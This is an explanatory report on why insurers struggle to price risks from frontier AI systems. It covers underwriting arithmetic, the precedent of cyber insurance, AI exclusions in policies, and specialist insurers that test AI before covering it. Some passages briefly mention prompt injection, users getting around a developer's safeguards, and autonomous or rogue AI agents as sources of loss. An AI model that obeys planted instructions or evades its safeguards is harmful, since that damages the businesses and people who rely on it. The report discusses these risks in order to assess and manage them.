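# The expertise gap between insurers and frontier AI developers

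## What an underwriter must judge and what the developers know

An insurer promises to pay for certain future losses in return for a premium. The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to take on a risk, at what price and on what terms. Underwriters have decades of records on house fires and car crashes, and plenty of independent engineers to ask. They have few of either for the most capable AI systems. The few companies that train these systems are known as frontier developers and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They employ most of the people who understand how the systems fail, and they keep most of the test results. The expertise gap is the difference between what these companies know and what an underwriter would need to know to insure the risk.

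The gap matters outside the insurance industry because many businesses refuse to buy from a supplier that cannot show proof of insurance, and because insurers have often set an industry's safety rules before governments did. Fire insurance underwriters founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still adopt its model codes, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An insurer that cannot tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one cannot insure AI suppliers or set safety rules for them well.

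### How an underwriter reaches a price

An underwriter starts by calculating the expected loss, which is how often a claim is likely to arise (frequency) multiplied by what it is likely to cost (severity). Suppose a company uses an AI agent to approve payments and wants cover against claims from customers whose money is misdirected. If the underwriter puts the chance of a claim in the coming year at 2 percent and its average cost at $500,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000.

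An insurer would charge more than $10,000 for the policy. It must hold capital to cover years when claims are above average, and its investors want a return on that capital, say $2,000 for this policy. The 2 percent estimate might also be wrong, so the underwriter adds $4,000 for uncertainty, which brings the total to $16,000. Commissions, salaries and taxes take a fifth of every premium, so the price is $16,000 ÷ 0.8 = $20,000.

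The 2 percent matters most, and in most kinds of insurance it comes from loss history, the record of past claims. If 10,000 similar companies bought cover last year and 200 of them claimed, the frequency is 2 percent. The method needs many similar policyholders (the companies that buy the insurance) and conditions that stay similar from one year to the next. Generative AI meets neither condition. Claims are still sparse, and their sizes vary widely. CSIS lists an award of 812 Canadian dollars over an answer from Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million fraud in which criminals used deepfakes of an engineering firm's executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS treats these as one kind of failure, although a deepfake fraud and a copyright dispute have little in common. With so few cases, an underwriter cannot yet sort them into classes and average each one. Past claims are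 also a poor guide to future ones. US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to figures from the specialist insurer Testudo that CSIS cites.

The alternative is a causal risk model, which derives the estimate from how failures happen. Insurers already price hurricane cover partly this way, because the record of major storms is short. The payment agent, for example, might handle 200,000 payments a year and wrongly approve one in 10,000, which makes 20 errors. Human reviewers catch 95 percent of those, so one gets through. If one such error in 50 leads to a claim, the frequency is again 2 percent. If the reviewers catch only 80 percent, four errors get through and the frequency rises to 8 percent, and if they catch nearly 99 percent, it falls to about half a percent.

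Claims files contain neither the agent's error rate nor the rate at which the company catches those errors. Insurers have to get the first by testing the agent and the second by examining how the company works. This pushes them towards causal models, which are only as good as the modeller's understanding of how losses occur. Actuaries can price from loss history without that understanding, so the move to causal models exposes what insurers do not know.

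An insurer that cannot tell careful applicants from careless ones may lose the careful ones. Suppose four-fifths of applicants have a true frequency of 0.5 percent and the rest have 8 percent. The average is still 2 percent, so $20,000 is right for the group. But with the same loadings, the careful companies should pay about $10,600 and the careless ones $57,500. If the careful ones decide the policy is overpriced and leave, the insurer keeps customers who each pay $20,000 and have expected losses of $40,000. Economists call this adverse selection. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) found a hint of it in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, conducted for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered serious incidents with it, tended to be keener on cover than others.

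### Knowledge, access and staff

An underwriter lacks three things, and an insurer could acquire one of them and still lack the other two.

Knowledge here means understanding how often AI systems fail, under what conditions and at what cost. Developers have some of this knowledge that insurers lack, but some of it nobody has. Jia and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind a generative model's output is often difficult or impossible to trace, even for the people who built the model. An underwriter also can't set a price from a good test score alone. They would need to show that the score correlates with the frequency of claims, then with their severity, and then that the relation holds across a whole portfolio. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve, reports no public demonstration of these steps.

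Access means being able to see information that companies do not publish, such as test results, incident logs and the controls around a system. Insurers see little of it even for ordinary customers. When the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025, it concluded that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. According to CSIS's account of the survey, underwriters often could not tell whether a customer used AI in its normal business, and they collected little information about it. Policyholders also have a reason to withhold their internal records, because an insurer might use them to contest a claim.

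For *Quantifying AI risks*, Urosevic interviewed James Bullock-Webster of the broker New Dawn Risk, whose team had noticed that underwriters understood risk but often lacked the technical background to evaluate an AI system. The team invited a developer who had built and sold a large language model to give underwriters at Lloyd's a two-hour seminar. That is long enough to learn where the technology is heading, but not to learn how to judge whether a safety test was well designed.

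### Insuring a deployer and insuring a developer

A deployer is a company, such as the payment company above, that uses an AI model in its own product or operations. Another company usually built the model. The deployer's risk depends mostly on what it lets the system do. The same model might draft advertising copy at one firm and screen job applicants at another, and only the second use exposes the firm to a discrimination suit. So the underwriter wants to know what the system may do without approval, which data it touches, the sum above which a human must sign off, and what happens after a wrong decision. An outsider can't see any of this, as Insurance Thought Leadership notes, but a willing customer can show it to an inspector. A deployer's losses are mostly of a familiar type and size.

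A frontier developer faces risk from every use of its model, including use by people who mean harm. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic named hostile use, replication, weapons applications and autonomous operation among its concerns, and acknowledged that its safeguards might fail or that users might get around them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) summarises these passages. To estimate how often such events might occur, an underwriter would have to judge what the model can do, how well its safeguards withstand determined attack, and how securely the company controls unreleased models. There is no loss history for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the best evidence is the company's own monitoring and evaluations (tests of what a system can do and how it fails), and an insurer would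 want to see the results. Anthropic told investors that these results may lead it to delay, restrict or cancel a release.

The two kinds of cover are connected because thousands of deployers run the same few models. If 1,000 payment companies like the one above each pay $20,000, the insurer collects $20 million a year. If their failures are independent, it can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $10 million in total, and a year with more than 35 claims would be rare. If all the companies instead run one model, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a defect that hits every one of them, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but a year with the defect costs $500 million, or 25 years of premiums. Claims from many policyholders at once that share one cause are called correlated losses, and the $2,000 set aside for capital in the example would be far too little to cover them.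 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at other developers. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers agree to cover customers against claims. For most other harms, the loss therefore stays with the deployer and its insurer. That insurer bears part of the frontier developer's risk but has no dealings with the developer, and so no obvious way to ask it questions.

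### The market in late 2026

Insurers have responded mainly by securing the right to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect for commercial general liability policies, which most US businesses carry to cover injury and damage to others. The exclusion was published by the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording that many American insurers use. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among them. In April the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. The exclusions can be very broad. W.R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because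 the plaintiff had mentioned the technology.

Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. Most existing policies do not mention AI. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a market split on whether AI is covered, with no clear standard and a risk of disputed claims where policies do not mention it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most clients had not checked whether they were still covered.

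The insurers' reasons relate to the expertise gap. One underwriter told the Financial Times in late 2025 that the outputs of AI models were "too much of a black box". Jia and colleagues tested generative AI against nine criteria that the industry has used since the 1980s to decide whether a risk is insurable. The worst problems were the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and the difficulty of verifying what a customer does with AI. Better expertise would help most with verification. It would help less with the largest possible loss, which can be catastrophic even when insurers understand the risk well.

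The caution has some merit. Before the financial crisis of 2008, insurers guaranteed mortgage securities whose workings they could not assess, and some needed bailouts. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites that episode but argues that insurers should demand sound risk management as a condition of cover, as they do for computer security, rather than refuse to insure. More than 90 percent of the buyers whom Jia and colleagues surveyed wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it, though it is unclear whether 10 percent would be nearly enough.

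Technology companies can still buy errors-and-omissions cover, which pays when a professional service or technology product fails a customer. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, insurers such as Hiscox, Hartford and Vouch price it on revenue, headcount, business sector and prior claims, as they would for a maker of payroll software. They may add a clause about AI, but they do not examine how the model behaves. In the payment example, a company whose reviewers catch 80 percent of errors would get the same quote as one whose reviewers catch 99 percent. A few specialist insurers do test or certify AI systems before covering them, but CSIS puts their policy limits (the most an insurer will pay under a policy) at $25 million to $50 million at best.

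### What cover the frontier developers hold

Those sums are small for the developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Anthropic's share filing shows that its insurance did not cover the whole settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The filing also discloses uncapped promises to compensate others and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

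Anthropic was blunter about catastrophes, warning in its filing that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, a frontier developer has now warned its investors about insurers' possible lack of expertise as a separate problem from their possible lack of money.

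It is not clear whether lack of knowledge or lack of capital limits coverage more. Kalinich told the Financial Times that the market does not yet have enough capacity for model providers, meaning capital that insurers are willing to commit. Insurers commit less capital to risks they cannot model, so some of the shortage may come from their lack of knowledge. The rest comes from correlated losses and would remain however much underwriters learned. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. The captive's owner would understand the risk, but it would still be covering losses largely with its own money.

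People who have studied the problem hold four views on what can be done. Some expect insurers not to acquire the expertise, because they can protect themselves with exclusions and low policy limits, much as they did in cyber insurance. Others think specialist insurers can close the gap by testing the systems they insure and pricing from the results. Proeve, among others, wants independent evaluators to supply the evidence to insurers, much as credit rating agencies do for lenders. Trout (2025), who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* while working at one of the specialist insurers, argues that frontier developers need a dedicated insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual they own together. Trout also argues that governments would have to require the insurance before anyone would form such an insurer.

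## The view that insurers will not acquire the expertise

Daniel Schwarcz teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. They expect insurers to sell AI cover without learning to judge AI systems. An insurer can stay solvent without knowing whether a particular customer's system is safe, by charging large companies more, capping what it will pay and excluding the worst events.

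In 2024 the governor of California vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for the harm their models cause. Supporters of such bills argue that companies will build safer systems if they have to pay for the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) replied in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that companies will turn to insurers to cover the cost, so the effect of liability depends on what insurers reward.

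### From missing data to crude prices

The argument starts from the lack of good data on past losses. The law does not require companies to report most AI incidents, and a company that has had one has good reason to keep quiet. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that sometimes even the victim cannot tell that AI played a part. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code that exploits it, the victim sees only the attack. Most incidents that become public were either too visible to hide or ended up in court, so they are a poor sample. They also become outdated quickly because the systems change and attackers adapt.

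Schwarcz and Wolff limit their pessimism to generative models and agents, whose failures range from a chatbot that quotes the wrong price, to an agent that transfers money to the wrong account, to a model that helps with a biological attack. Crashes of self-driving cars, by contrast, are hard to conceal and may be frequent enough to model well. A few insurers have also guaranteed the performance of AI on narrow tasks for years.

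An insurer without loss history could still build a causal risk model, but someone would first have to examine the customer's system, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers will employ people who can. An insurer could bring in a technology firm, as some cyber insurers have, but brokers and clients would press the insurer to keep the check short, and it might lose business to a less demanding rival. AI losses also fall under several kinds of policy, including general liability, cyber and errors-and-omissions cover, which gives insurers fewer chances to build expertise in a single product.

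Even a skilled inspector would need to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on that beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The figures they cite are weak evidence for this. In a 2025 Accenture survey, only 20 percent of companies were confident that they could secure their generative models, but low confidence doesn't show that nobody knows what works. In an IBM study from the same year, 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls (limits on who can use a system) for their AI. The IBM finding may even count against the argument, since an underwriter needs no deep knowledge of AI to ask who can log in. Schwarcz and Wolff also don't say how many of the companies without a breach had access controls, which one would need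 to know to tell whether the controls help.

An insurer that can't assess its customers will base premiums on their revenue and sector. Suppose the company from the earlier example, whose AI agent approves payments, trains its reviewers to catch 95 percent of the agent's errors instead of 80 percent. Its expected loss falls from $40,000 a year to $10,000. An insurer that could see the change would cut the premium from $57,500 to $20,000, and the saving might well pay for the training. An insurer that looks only at revenue and sector would charge the same. The company would still gain a little, because it bears some costs of an error itself, but most of the benefit would go to the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that companies will learn from such prices that safety work doesn't pay.

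People who hold this view expect insurers to handle the largest risks through exclusions and low policy limits. The exclusions that spread in 2026 fit that prediction.

### The cyber insurance precedent

Most of the evidence for this view comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from data theft and other attacks on computer systems. The market grew quickly after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers began to sue, and by 2015 the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people, according to a Ponemon Institute study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite. Insurers covered these breaches first, partly because the reporting law had produced some data on them.

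In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would do for computer security what they had done for fire safety. On 22 October the Department of Homeland Security brought 60 people, ten of them from insurers, to Arlington, Virginia, to ask what was holding back the cyber insurance market. The department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) records the hope that insurers would spread good practice by setting premiums according to how well customers protected themselves. Many people also thought insurers were better placed than regulators, because insurers held the claims data and could revise their demands every year. The participants were less sure, saying that insurers had good data on breaches of personal information but little on anything else, and that there were no agreed standards or metrics for comparing companies' security.

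Thomas Finan, who had led the department's work on cyber insurance, told Congress in March 2016 that officials had hoped underwriters would identify the digital equivalent of sprinklers, but that they were "not there yet" (Finan 2016, *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management*). Underwriters had told the department that they did not usually spend weeks testing a customer's defences and had stopped asking its IT staff hundreds of detailed questions. Instead they usually asked 20 to 25 basic ones, enough to turn away only the worst-prepared applicants.

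Insurers' own documents give a more mixed picture. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues asked how insurers priced cyber risk and whether they could tell one client's risk from another's. The study examined nearly 200 policies, according to Weber (2018) in *RAND draft report on cyber insurance sees more exclusions from IoT*. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, reprinted the researchers' summary of the results. Many policies used a simple flat rate, while others took account of the customer's revenue or assets, its industry and the policy terms. The more sophisticated ones also included security controls, which the insurer learned about from a questionnaire.

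So Schwarcz and Wolff are broadly right about crude pricing, but some insurers charged according to customers' security well before the ransomware losses described below. Those insurers still relied on what customers told them. The study compared pricing formulas, so it can't show whether the underwriters could have judged a network's security by inspecting it.

Customers often gave insurers wrong information. Insurers commonly asked about multi-factor authentication, which makes a user supply a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could answer yes in good faith, having forgotten some old accounts that lacked it. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership that half the time, applicants who ticked yes had not deployed it properly. His figure is an insider's impression rather than a count.

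Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, then exposed how little insurers had checked. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a huge rise in claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not foreseen, after which many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Trout puts the worst losses in 2020 and 2021 and blames the pandemic. Staff began working from home, which created security holes that IT departments were not ready for, and criminals exploited the fear and confusion. Few other institutions foresaw this, and both premiums and the share of them that insurers paid out in claims have since returned to their earlier levels. Trout's explanation is plausible for 2020 and 2021, but it can't account for a rise that began in 2019, and insurers could have checked their customers' defences without foreseeing a pandemic.

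Insurers also learned less from these claims than they might have. When a policyholder suffers an attack, its insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. An insurer could therefore pay a claim without learning which safeguard had failed. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about much else, also acknowledges that lawyers do this.

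### What cyber insurers did after the losses

Trout (2026) replied directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, while employed at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with an obvious interest in the answer. Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome their lack of information. They no longer rely only on an annual questionnaire, but also scan their policyholders continuously for weaknesses. They have formed partnerships with large cloud providers, which already hold much of the information underwriters need. They now also agree on certain controls that a customer must have, such as multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of attack.

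Proeve's account of the timing is similar. It took the ransomware wave, he writes, to make the industry verify what applicants said.

Wolff has since given cyber insurers some credit too, writing in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that they became better at advising customers on how to protect their systems as incidents and data accumulated. She added that regulators became more active after an attack on a major US oil pipeline, so insurers were not solely responsible for the improvement. She still thinks AI is the harder case because it is more complex and changes faster.

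Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call worries about insuring AI liability exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI cover to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. Romanosky and colleagues put US cyber premiums at about $2 billion a year at the time of their study, and Abraham and Sharkey now describe a $16.6 billion business. This growth doesn't refute Schwarcz and Wolff, who accept that the cyber market grew but argue that insurers learned little about their customers' security as it did.

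The record of cyber insurance is too mixed to support a prediction that insurers will never learn. Cyber insurers did learn, but only after years of official encouragement had achieved little and heavy losses forced them to. An insurer can survive learning from losses if claims are frequent and moderate in size, as they might be for companies that use AI agents to handle payments. Learning that way about the worst accidents a frontier developer might cause would ruin it.

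### Why outside scanning does not carry over to AI

Firms such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard made it cheap for insurers to check on cyber insurance customers. They examine a company's network from the public internet, looking for open ports (connection points that accept outside traffic), faulty security certificates and signs of malicious software. An underwriter can use the resulting score without inspecting the company on site.

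Proeve argues in Insurance Thought Leadership that this won't work for AI. An insurer could probe a public chatbot for weakness to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. But it would learn nothing about an agent like the payment company's, whose permissions and human checks are visible only from inside the company.

Data from cloud providers might help a little more. A company that hosts a model can probably see how heavily a customer uses it and which version it runs. But the host cannot see the customer's own procedures, such as whether an employee reads each payment before it goes out.

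Required controls carry over best to AI. Trout suggests that insurers could refuse to cover an AI vendor that lacks certain protections against prompt injection. An insurer could also require a person to approve every payment above $10,000, a rule it could write without understanding the model. But it would need access to the company to check that staff follow the rule. Proeve reports that most AI underwriting today relies on governance, meaning a company's procedures for approving AI systems and its human oversight of them. Cyber insurers underwrote this way for years before the ransomware losses, and it served them badly.

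Liability gives insurers their own reason not to inspect clients' systems. Proeve learned at the cyber firm that an insurer can face an errors-and-omissions claim if it scans a client's network from inside, finds a weakness and does nothing about it, so the safest course is not to know. He thinks AI makes this worse because the weaknesses are harder to define and no patch exists to fix them.

The part of the cyber remedy that needed the least cooperation from customers transfers worst to AI agents. To inspect an AI agent, an insurer needs the customer's consent and someone competent to do the inspection. Schwarcz and Wolff's case is stronger for AI agents than for cyber insurance, where insurers eventually found a way around both problems.

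### Whether a public agency would know more

Schwarcz and Wolff want rules that apply before harm occurs, requiring companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests early. They welcome S.B. 53, which California adopted in September 2025 in place of the vetoed bill. The law requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. It relies little on financial penalties, which it limits to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

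The history of cyber incident reporting supports the first part of this programme. After the 2012 workshop, the Department of Homeland Security set up a working group of about ten brokers and underwriters and 25 security professionals. By September 2015, as Finan told Congress, the group had agreed on 16 kinds of information that companies should share about each incident, including its cause, its cost and the controls that had failed. But sharing was to be voluntary, and the department was not building a database itself. It was 2022 before a federal law required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and that requirement had still not taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025. Insurers had known for a decade what data they wanted but had no power to make anyone supply it. A government can require companies to supply such data without having great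 expertise in AI.

Audits and tests require someone with the expertise to choose the tests and interpret the results. Trout objects that a government agency "will also struggle", since virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry. Schwarcz and Wolff largely concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require and how to limit catastrophic risks. They still think regulation is the only workable option, though they expect regulators to make mistakes.

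An agency has one advantage as an inspector, because companies can't leave it for a less demanding competitor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* bases its case for compulsory insurance on a different advantage, which is that an insurer has a financial reason to judge risk well. It pays when it underestimates a risk and loses the client when it overestimates one. An insurer could obtain the expertise by hiring the same specialists that an independent inspection body would, or by paying an outside firm to do the evaluation. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that it would want to while its clients resist inspection and its rivals do without it.

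The two camps disagree much less about reporting. Trout also calls S.B. 53 a step in the right direction and wants insurers to standardise and share their incident data. In Tufts Now, Wolff concedes that better disclosure could widen the range of AI risks insurers can price.

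## The view that specialist insurers can test what they insure

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers will employ people who can examine an AI system. A few specialist firms now do, and some of them tested AI systems as a business before they sold insurance. These firms think an underwriter can estimate the chance of a claim from tests, without waiting years for losses to accumulate. "We can project out the probability of that model failing," said Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the Canadian firm Armilla, in an interview reported in Thaler's *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*. He says Armilla has tested many AI systems and knows from the results how likely failure is in different industries and uses, and what it might cost.

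### How a test can replace a claims record

An AI system that is already in use is much easier to study than a nuclear plant. Engineers can test the plant's pumps and valves, but they can't put the whole plant through a thousand accidents to see how often it melts down. A tester can copy the AI system, give it invented cases, count the failures and repeat the tests after the next update, for little more than the cost of the computing.

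Take the payment company again, whose agent wrongly approves one payment in 10,000. Suppose an underwriter tests the agent on a million fake payment requests that resemble real ones. If the agent gets 100 wrong, the underwriter can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. If everything else in the example stays the same, the chance of a claim in the coming year is between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. To get the same precision from loss history, an insurer would need about 100 claims, or a year of records from 5,000 similar companies. Even a test with 100,000 payments and about ten errors would narrow the range to between 1 and 3.7 percent.

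The calculation assumes that the fake requests resemble the real ones. Zillow's algorithm for pricing houses worked in testing but then lost $300 million in the real market. Sue Turner, an insurance company director, gave this example at a panel summarised in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026). The test also leaves out the human reviewers. An insurer could measure how many errors they catch by adding deliberate ones to their queue, but only if the company agreed.

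Testing works best for failures that are common and cause small losses. If a tester runs a system *n* times and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure, and each run has to reproduce the conditions in which the failure would occur.

### Munich Re's in-house team

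Munich Re is one of the world's largest reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. At the end of 2018 it launched aiSure, a policy that pays when an AI model performs worse than promised. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few customers bought the policy at first, but demand grew and Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021. In 2023 an actuary based in San Francisco led the team's North American underwriting, according to *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023). Munich Re employs these specialists itself and bears the losses on the policies.

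A typical customer sells an AI product and wants to guarantee that it works. Barkr, for example, uses AI to value luxury goods that people offer as security for loans. If a lender accepts a watch that Barkr valued at $50,000 and can sell it for $42,000, Barkr owes the lender the $8,000 difference, and Munich Re covers Barkr. Munich Re's product page, *aiSure*, also lists Deep Instinct, which blocks malicious software, SeismicAI, which gives early warning of earthquakes, and LiveEO, which uses satellite images to check whether goods come from deforested land. All of them do narrow tasks where someone can later check whether the model was right, which makes it possible to count errors and agree on a threshold in advance.

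Schwarcz and Wolff had already made an exception for guarantees like these, so Munich Re's record does little to refute them. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" and contrasts it with policies that protect against catastrophe. It now also advertises cover for discrimination, copyright infringement and false statements by generative models, where the right answer is often harder to establish. The company warns that an AI system repeats a mistake until somebody finds and corrects it. A single flaw could therefore produce a series of claims under one policy, where an underwriter might have expected scattered errors.

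Other insurers can use the team's knowledge. In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling performance cover to AI developers and vendors, with an initial limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, as Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Mosaic's cyber underwriters write and sell the policies, while Munich Re's aiSure supplies the technical foundation and underwriting expertise, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Mosaic could therefore enter the market without first building its own team of AI testers, but it has to trust Munich Re's team. The insurer iTOO has a similar arrangement for South Africa.

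### Armilla and delegated authority

Armilla began by selling software for evaluating AI systems. It took part in the Lloyd's of London start-up programme in 2023 and launched liability insurance in April 2025. It is still small, with between 11 and 100 employees according to the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*. As a coverholder, it issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, and it doesn't put up most of the money behind those policies.

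Lloyd's is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, put up capital and take on risks. Normally a broker brings a risk to a syndicate, whose underwriters accept or decline it. A syndicate can also sign an agreement that lets another firm, called a coverholder, accept risks for it within set limits. The coverholder earns a commission and the syndicate pays the claims, according to *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* (agentinsured-eu.pages.dev). Outside Lloyd's, a firm with this kind of authority is called a managing general agent.

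For AI risks, the arrangement lets a syndicate use a tester's judgement without employing any testers. The expertise gap remains, though, because someone at the syndicate still has to decide whether Armilla's tests are any good. Until there are enough claims to settle the question, the syndicate depends on a firm that earns commission on every policy. A cautious syndicate would keep the limits low and share the risk with others, and Armilla's cover fits that pattern. *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026), written for Armilla, gives the limit as $25 million per company and names Chaucer, Swiss Re, Axis Capital, Convex and Greenlight Re as backers.

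Armilla sells vendors a performance guarantee and sells deployers liability insurance, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. Its tests can affect what the liability policy covers as well as its price. Armilla has said that the policy would have covered Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a discount that didn't exist, if the chatbot's performance had fallen well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. If a chatbot got 95 percent of its answers right when Armilla tested it, a fall to 85 percent would probably count. But on that description, the policy might not cover a single expensive mistake by a chatbot that was still 95 percent accurate, even though many customers will have that kind of loss in mind when they buy it.

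Armilla told Buckley's panel that technical evaluations are a core input to its underwriting decisions. It said it had turned away some applicants because their controls were immature and it could not confidently assess the risks of their sector and use of AI. It often refers such applicants to partners who can help them improve. This is Armilla's own account, but an insurer that was only collecting premiums would have little reason to refuse anyone.

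Armilla runs only some of the tests itself, and customers can supply an evaluation. Since October 2025 it has also taken data from outside firms through a partnership programme, announced in *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* (2025). The first partner was Trustible, whose software helps companies manage AI according to published standards. Trustible's customers can use its data to apply for cover faster, and Armilla says better governance should lead to lower premiums. But these data mostly concern a company's procedures, and cyber insurers relied on the same kind of information before the ransomware losses.

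Eticas, which became a partner in 2026, supplies something closer to a measurement. It audits AI systems in use, checking them from outside against a standard. Its founder, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, told Dawson that for language models in education, Eticas has suggested keeping unnoticed harm or drift below 2 percent of cases. For systems that screen job applicants or patients, it checks whether the outcomes match the make-up of the population they affect. An underwriter at Armilla can use such figures as evidence of how often a system fails, but still has to work out how many failures would lead to a claim.

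### From test to warranty at a loan company

Armilla's agreement with MKIII shows the whole method. MKIII sells a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. Its customers are credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. The model uses more than 4,000 variables about a borrower and draws on over five million past loans. A credit union would normally run a long pilot first, because it takes months or years to learn whether the predictions were right.

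Armilla tested how accurate the model was for different kinds of borrower, how fairly it treated them and how well it held up under changed conditions. It then set accuracy thresholds and issued a performance warranty. According to Armilla's announcement (2025), the warranty pays for losses that result if the model's accuracy falls below a threshold. The announcement doesn't give the thresholds, the policy limit or the price.

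An example with invented figures shows how the warranty might work. In testing, 3 of every 100 borrowers the model approves fail to repay, and the warranty covers defaults above 4 in 100. A credit union then makes 1,000 loans on the model's advice, and 60 borrowers default, 20 more than the warranty allows. If the credit union loses $7,000 on each default, it can claim $140,000 for the extra 20. The insurer could price this warranty reasonably well because there are many past loans whose outcomes are known.

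The insurer would have more trouble with a recession. Borrowers everywhere who had looked safe would start to default, and all the credit unions that use the model might claim in the same year. Tests on loans from good years would not show how large those claims could be.

It is also unclear who would pay claims. In its announcement, Armilla names Chaucer, Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Axis Capital as its backers. Munich Re lists the same MKIII model on its product page as one that aiSure insures, and says the cover includes shifts in borrowers' behaviour. Neither company mentions the other, so an outsider can't tell whether they share the risk or one replaced the other.

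### AIUC's standard, tests and policies

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout worked, sells certification and insurance together. According to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), its founders had worked at Anthropic, at the model-testing organisation METR and in consumer insurance, and they announced $15 million of funding in July 2025. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

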